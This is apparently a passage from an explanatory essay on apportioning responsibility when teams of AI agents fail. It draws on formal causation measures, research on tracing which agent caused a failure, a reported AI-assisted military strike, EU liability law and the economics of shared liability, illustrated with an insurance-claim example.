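In the 11 to 0 vote, N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, N is 0 and each majority voter's degree is 1. A party that was not a cause has a degree of 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds a case in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The larger voter's degree is 1. The smaller voter's is 1/2, because one change, such as the larger voter splitting the eight votes evenly, would make the other three decisive.

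The same rule gives these results in the insurance claim:

| What happened | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| The insurer and Cedar both failed to send a warning, and either warning would have been enough | 1 for each company |
| Cedar skipped the calibration and the new sensor was also faulty, and either fault would have disabled it | 1/2 for each fault |
| Three of the insurer's agents voted 3 to 0 to refuse a valid claim | 1/2 for each vote |
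| A flaw in the model they share produced all three votes | 1 for the flaw |

An insurer that examined only the three votes would miss the most important cause. The table also shows that degrees can't be used as shares of the loss. The two companies that sent no warning each have a degree of 1, so each would owe the pedestrian's full $40,000 loss, or $80,000 between them.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

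Suppose a claims officer closes a claim believing there is a 5% chance that nobody tested the sensors. The officer's degree of blame for closing a claim on an untested repair is then 0.05. If a careful officer would have noticed the blank field in the file and put the chance at 60%, a court might use 0.6 instead. Chockler and Halpern point out that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known.

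By design, the definitions leave out a party's intentions and what else it could have done, so they cannot settle moral questions by themselves. The answers also depend on which facts the analyst includes. Billy's throw becomes a cause in a simple model of the broken bottle that does not record whose rock hit it. Cedar and the insurer could each propose, in good faith, a model of the accident that makes the other look worse.

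### Procedures with a single decider

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies whether the design of a procedure can prevent such disputes. It counts a party as responsible if, at some point, that party could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more parties are responsible. For example, suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

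They prove that a procedure with two parties can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, able to secure any outcome alone. With more parties, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier steps select one party to decide. Meeting this condition is not enough, since Congress can secure either outcome in the example and responsibility is still diffuse.

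The insurer could meet the condition by having the triage agent send each claim to either the assessment agent or the officer, and giving the recipient full power to approve or refuse it. The recipient is then solely responsible for the decision. But if the insurer requires both to approve a large payment, either could have stopped it, and both are responsible when it goes wrong. A second approval can make the system safer while making responsibility less clear, so an insurer should not remove checks merely to make one party responsible.

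The theorem covers procedures in which parties act in turn and know all the earlier moves. It doesn't cover a secret majority vote, which avoids diffusion without a dictator. However, in such a vote among 11 people, nobody can guarantee the result alone, so nobody is responsible for it by this definition. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each voter would still have a degree of responsibility of 1/6 after a unanimous vote.

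### How well faults can be traced

These definitions assume that someone knows what happened. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could work out what happened from the logs of AI agent teams. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems and defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

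The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. A model that read the whole log at once was better at naming the agent, while one that read it step by step was better at finding the error.

Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the visible failure, traces the information behind it backwards, and looks for loops in which agents repeat a step without progress. A language model then judges whether repairing each suspect step would have saved the task. The table compares results when the model is not given the task's correct answer, for systems designed by hand and systems generated by an algorithm.

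| Method | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| Step by step | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

An investigator using the best of these methods would still identify the wrong agent in at least a quarter of cases. That may be accurate enough for choosing which log to read first, but not for deciding who is liable.

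High scores on some other tests may be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark whose designers had inserted errors into agents' runs. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

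More capable models do not remove the difficulty either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on long runs by single agents. No model found the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. A small model trained for this task did better, so some of the skill can be learned.

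A failed run may often have no decisive step. About 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' data had no single turning point. In most of the failed customer-service runs that *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined, the agent had left out something it should have done, so there was no decisive action. The missing warning to the driver is this kind of failure.

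Experts also disagree about what counts as the failing step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who labelled 289 logs independently differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. The paper concludes that tests with a single correct answer understate what models can do, and that a model should offer several explanations with reasons.

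Even a precise definition of the decisive error includes a judgement about roles. Suppose Cedar skips the sensor test and the officer, whose job is to check that it was done, misses the omission. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes Cedar's error the decisive one because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would assign the decisive error to the officer, because the claim could still have ended well until the officer missed the problem. The insurer has to choose between these definitions itself, even with better software.

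### The records an investigator needs

Chen and colleagues used 220 failures to test how much more detailed records help a model find the agent and step that caused a failure. A model given only what each agent had written identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 66% for the agent and 30% for the step when it was also given the agents' inputs, their instructions and the system's design. Being able to rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on the step to 33%.

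Reid and colleagues would add an identity for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named owner. They also want a record of what each agent inferred from a message, so that an investigator can see where a false belief began. In the claim, these records are scattered:

| Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| What the assessment agent read, concluded and did | The insurer |
| What the driver asked for, and how the personal agent understood it | The driver and the agent's supplier |
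| The quoting agent's instructions and the mechanics' notes | Cedar |
| When the money moved, and on whose approval | The payment service |
| The exact version of a model, needed for a rerun | The model's developer |

The insurer sees only what Cedar's agent wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that, with only such output, developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied. Cedar also has a reason to withhold its notes after an accident. The contract should therefore specify which records each company must keep, for how long, and who may see them after an injury.

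Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping can solve the problems of missing records and hard-to-find errors. The evidence supports this for missing records, but more weakly for hard-to-find errors, because models with full records still missed most of the decisive steps, and experts with full logs disagreed.

### The school strike in Minab

A military case shows how a dispute can continue when outsiders lack the records. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab, southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children, and that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

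Outlets have reported problems at several points in the process that led to the Minab school strike. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek.

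Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike and said that a human makes the final decision.

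*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that by July the US administration had not directly accepted blame for the strike or released the findings of a Pentagon investigation. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

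Many of these statements could be true at once. Software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record, and the person who makes the final decision may lack the time or information to notice the mistake. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, although many officers work in parallel and may have reviewed targets beforehand. If the reports are right, an updated record or a refusal by an officer could have spared the school, so several causes may have a high degree of responsibility. Outsiders cannot establish this without records of what the system displayed and what the officers checked.

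### Legal duties along the chain

The law can assign duties before an accident, so an investigator does not have to start by working out what caused it. The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The insurer could be both if it builds an assessment agent on another company's model. The driver is neither a provider nor a deployer, because their use of the personal agent is private.

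For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance claims, so these duties would probably not apply to the agents in the example. Lighter duties still apply, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Under the Act, the duties for the listed uses were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. A health insurer has to check the current start date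 as well as the list.

The Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, and victims must seek compensation under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If defective sensor software injured the pedestrian, the maker would have to pay even if it had been careful. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can try to recover part of it from the others.

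The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a driver whose valid insurance claim an agent refused. The missing warning was a failure of service between two companies, so the pedestrian would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law instead and prove that someone had a duty to send the warning.

### Who can act at each governance tier

Legal duties help only if the responsible party can change something. In Reid and colleagues' three tiers, that party can change less as more organisations take part.

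| Tier | Who can act | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The insurer can log, limit and stop every agent, with its vendor's help | Harm from many reasonable actions, which nobody can trace to one agent |
| Federated | Each company controls its own agents, and the shared framework sets common rules | Faults that a member has no incentive to repair and others cannot reach |
| Open | The insurer can restrict its own agent, while shared identity systems and standards need collective action | Harm across many agents that no organisation can see or prevent |

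Privacy illustrates the last gap. Suppose one repair shop's agent reveals when a driver is at work, another reveals the driver's address, and a third reveals that the car is in the workshop. Each leak looks minor, but a burglar could combine them to work out when the house is empty. Reid and colleagues warn that no single company can notice such a combination. They point policymakers to gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but do not recommend particular laws.

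Within one organisation, they suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that someone is accountable even when no decisive actor can be found afterwards. The insurer could name an owner for closing claims, who would answer for a missing warning whichever agent should have sent it. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had a similar role while the work was under way.

### One answerable party or shared liability?

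If a single party is answerable, the pedestrian does not have to work out which agent failed. That party also has a reason to collect records and close gaps between the other parties. The main objection is that the others may become careless if someone else always pays.

Suppose a sensor test costs Cedar $50 and lowers the chance of a $40,000 injury by 1 in 500. The test prevents an expected loss of $80, so it is worth doing.

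| Who pays for the injury | What Cedar expects to save by testing | Does Cedar test unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar alone | $80 | Yes |
| Cedar and the insurer, half each | $40 | No |
| The insurer alone | $0 | No |

If the two companies split liability evenly, neither gains enough to pay for the test alone, even though the split looks fair. If the insurer is liable for everything, it gains $80 from a test that costs $50, so it has a reason to pay Cedar for the test or require it in the contract. Making Cedar alone liable also works here, but only because Cedar controls the test. It would give the insurer no reason to send the warning.

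The case for a single answerable party is therefore strongest when that party can influence the others, as the insurer can within its repair network. The insurer can compensate the pedestrian and then recover money from Cedar under a contract that sets out each party's duties. Shared liability is still useful as a backstop because the answerable company may be bankrupt or abroad.

If the insurer names the claims officer who approved the file as the responsible party, it may punish someone who had 120 files to review that day and no power to change the workload. Human oversight then serves mainly to provide someone to blame. The insurer would do better to name whoever sets the staffing, the approval rules and the terms with other companies.

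In open environments, there may be nobody to hold responsible. For example, a driver could suffer a loss when their agent deals with another agent whose owner nobody can identify. Many countries already compensate victims of unidentified drivers from funds paid for by motor insurers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay victims without first tracing the fault, but someone would have to decide which companies contribute and which losses it covers.
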